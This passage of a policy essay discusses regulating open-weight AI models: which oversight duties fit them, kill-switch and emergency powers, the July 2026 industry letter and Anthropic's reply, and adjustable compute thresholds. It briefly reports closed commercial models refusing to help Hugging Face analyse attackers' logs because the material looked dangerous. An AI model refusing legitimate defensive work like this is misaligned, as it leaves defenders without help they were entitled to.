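| Publish a framework or transparency report | Possible | Possible |
| Test before release | Possible, with safeguards in place | Possible, but the tests need to cover versions without safeguards |
| Watch for misuse | Possible in the developer's own logs | Possible only on the developer's own service |
| Report incidents | Possible once the developer notices | Depends largely on users, hosts or victims |
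| Protect the weights from theft | Possible for as long as the model exists | Pointless after release |
| Withdraw the model | Possible | The developer can take down its own copy and no others |

Publication duties thus suit open models well, unlike duties that depend on controlling a model after release. SB 53 partly reflects this by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they protect "unreleased" weights. The EU Act requires adequate cybersecurity for any model with systemic risk, but this can have little effect on an open model once its weights are released.

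Emergency powers have the same limit. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order against an open model could stop its developer from offering the weights and perhaps stop American companies from hosting it, but it couldn't remove copies already on people's laptops. Another House proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers' access. thezvi observes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill applies only to hosted models, so open models are excluded because nobody can switch them off.

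Whistleblowers could reveal what a foreign lab knew before it published a model, but whistleblower laws may not protect the lab's employees. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with too little compute to bring its developer under California's AI-specific protection. Even if a Chinese lab trained a model above 10^26 operations, a state labour law would probably not protect someone employed in Beijing. An engineer in China who contacted an American official might also risk much worse than losing her job.

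### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

Kimi K3 set off a public dispute over these questions. Within days, there were reports that American officials might restrict the use of Chinese open models. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, joined over the weekend. More than a hundred others eventually signed, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, but Anthropic did not.

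The letter's economic case is strong. A hospital or school can build on an open model without training its own or paying frontier prices for every task. It can also keep its data on its own machines and change suppliers. Competition between hosts and developers should bring prices down. The letter asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to help start-ups and researchers get compute.

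The letter also defends distillation as an ordinary technique, which software developer Simon Willison (2026) called its one surprising point. The signatories want targeted legal and commercial rules against unlawful copying of closed models rather than sweeping restrictions on distillation.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a "public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are not the people likely to build weapons. He favours stricter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

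The letter and Amodei agree on more than the headlines suggested. The letter concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Amodei accepts most of what the letter says about access and customers' control. They disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers, and about how much anyone should have to prove before a release.

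The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence for the letter's argument about defence. When the company tried to analyse the attackers' logs, closed commercial models refused because the material looked dangerous. Hugging Face used the Chinese open model GLM 5.2 instead, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. Nvidia, which launched an alliance for open security tools three days after the letter, says defenders need models they can inspect and run themselves. The incident supports that, though closed developers could solve much of the problem by giving verified defenders less restricted versions. The attack is little evidence of how dangerous open models are, because it was carried out by OpenAI models whose weights were not public.

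Amodei's best counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. Developers can repair software in days, however, and an open model can help them find the flaws. The GLM 5.3 result shows that the same speed can help an attacker when the repair doesn't reach users soon enough. Whether openness is safer may therefore depend on how long defence takes in each field, which a single rule for all open models would ignore.

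The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If that means waiting until someone has suffered harm, it is an event trigger, and for an open model it comes after the developer's only chance to prevent the harm. If a test result counts as demonstrating harm, their position is close to Amodei's. He would use testing to determine whether open models pose a higher risk, and he mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make them safer. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

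Both sides have money at stake. Axios notes that Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while cheap open models put pressure on Anthropic's prices. The Decoder reports that OpenAI was said to be lobbying against open weights even after it signed. In the headline of *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) argues that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". That overstates Amodei's position, since developers could still release a model that passed the tests. But the most capable open models would be the most likely to fail, and they compete most directly with Claude.

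### The fear of a movable threshold

Open-model advocates also worry about what a regulator might do with a law after it passes. The first analysis of the FRONTIER Act that Zvi Mowshowitz saw concluded that the bill would not kill open source but was awful anyway, because the regulator could move the thresholds. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) also describes the thresholds as adjustable by rule. But the bill lets the regulator only raise the compute threshold, so changing it could release open models from duties but couldn't bring new ones in.

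The worry had more basis under SB 1047. From 2027, a state agency could have raised or lowered the compute thresholds for both training and fine-tuning. The bill kept its cost conditions of $100 million and $10 million in the statute, which would still have protected most small developers. For SB 53, legislators removed a power that would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the bill covered, according to the California State Assembly analysis, and had the Department of Technology make recommendations instead. In the EU, the Commission can lower its threshold without a new statute, and an open model above the new threshold would lose its exemption.

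Mowshowitz answers that no law can both deal with catastrophic risks and guarantee that anyone may upload any model, whatever the government decides. He is right if the guarantee is absolute. But a developer deciding whether to spend $10 million on an open model has good reason to ask what the rules will be when training ends. A capability test announced in advance and limited to a few grave dangers would answer that question better than a promise that officials will use their discretion sensibly.

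No threshold helps if the legislature has no jurisdiction over the developer. A strict American law might keep Meta from releasing a dangerous model while a foreign lab published an equally capable one a few months later, which Americans could still download. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons, since an engineered virus would threaten its own population too.
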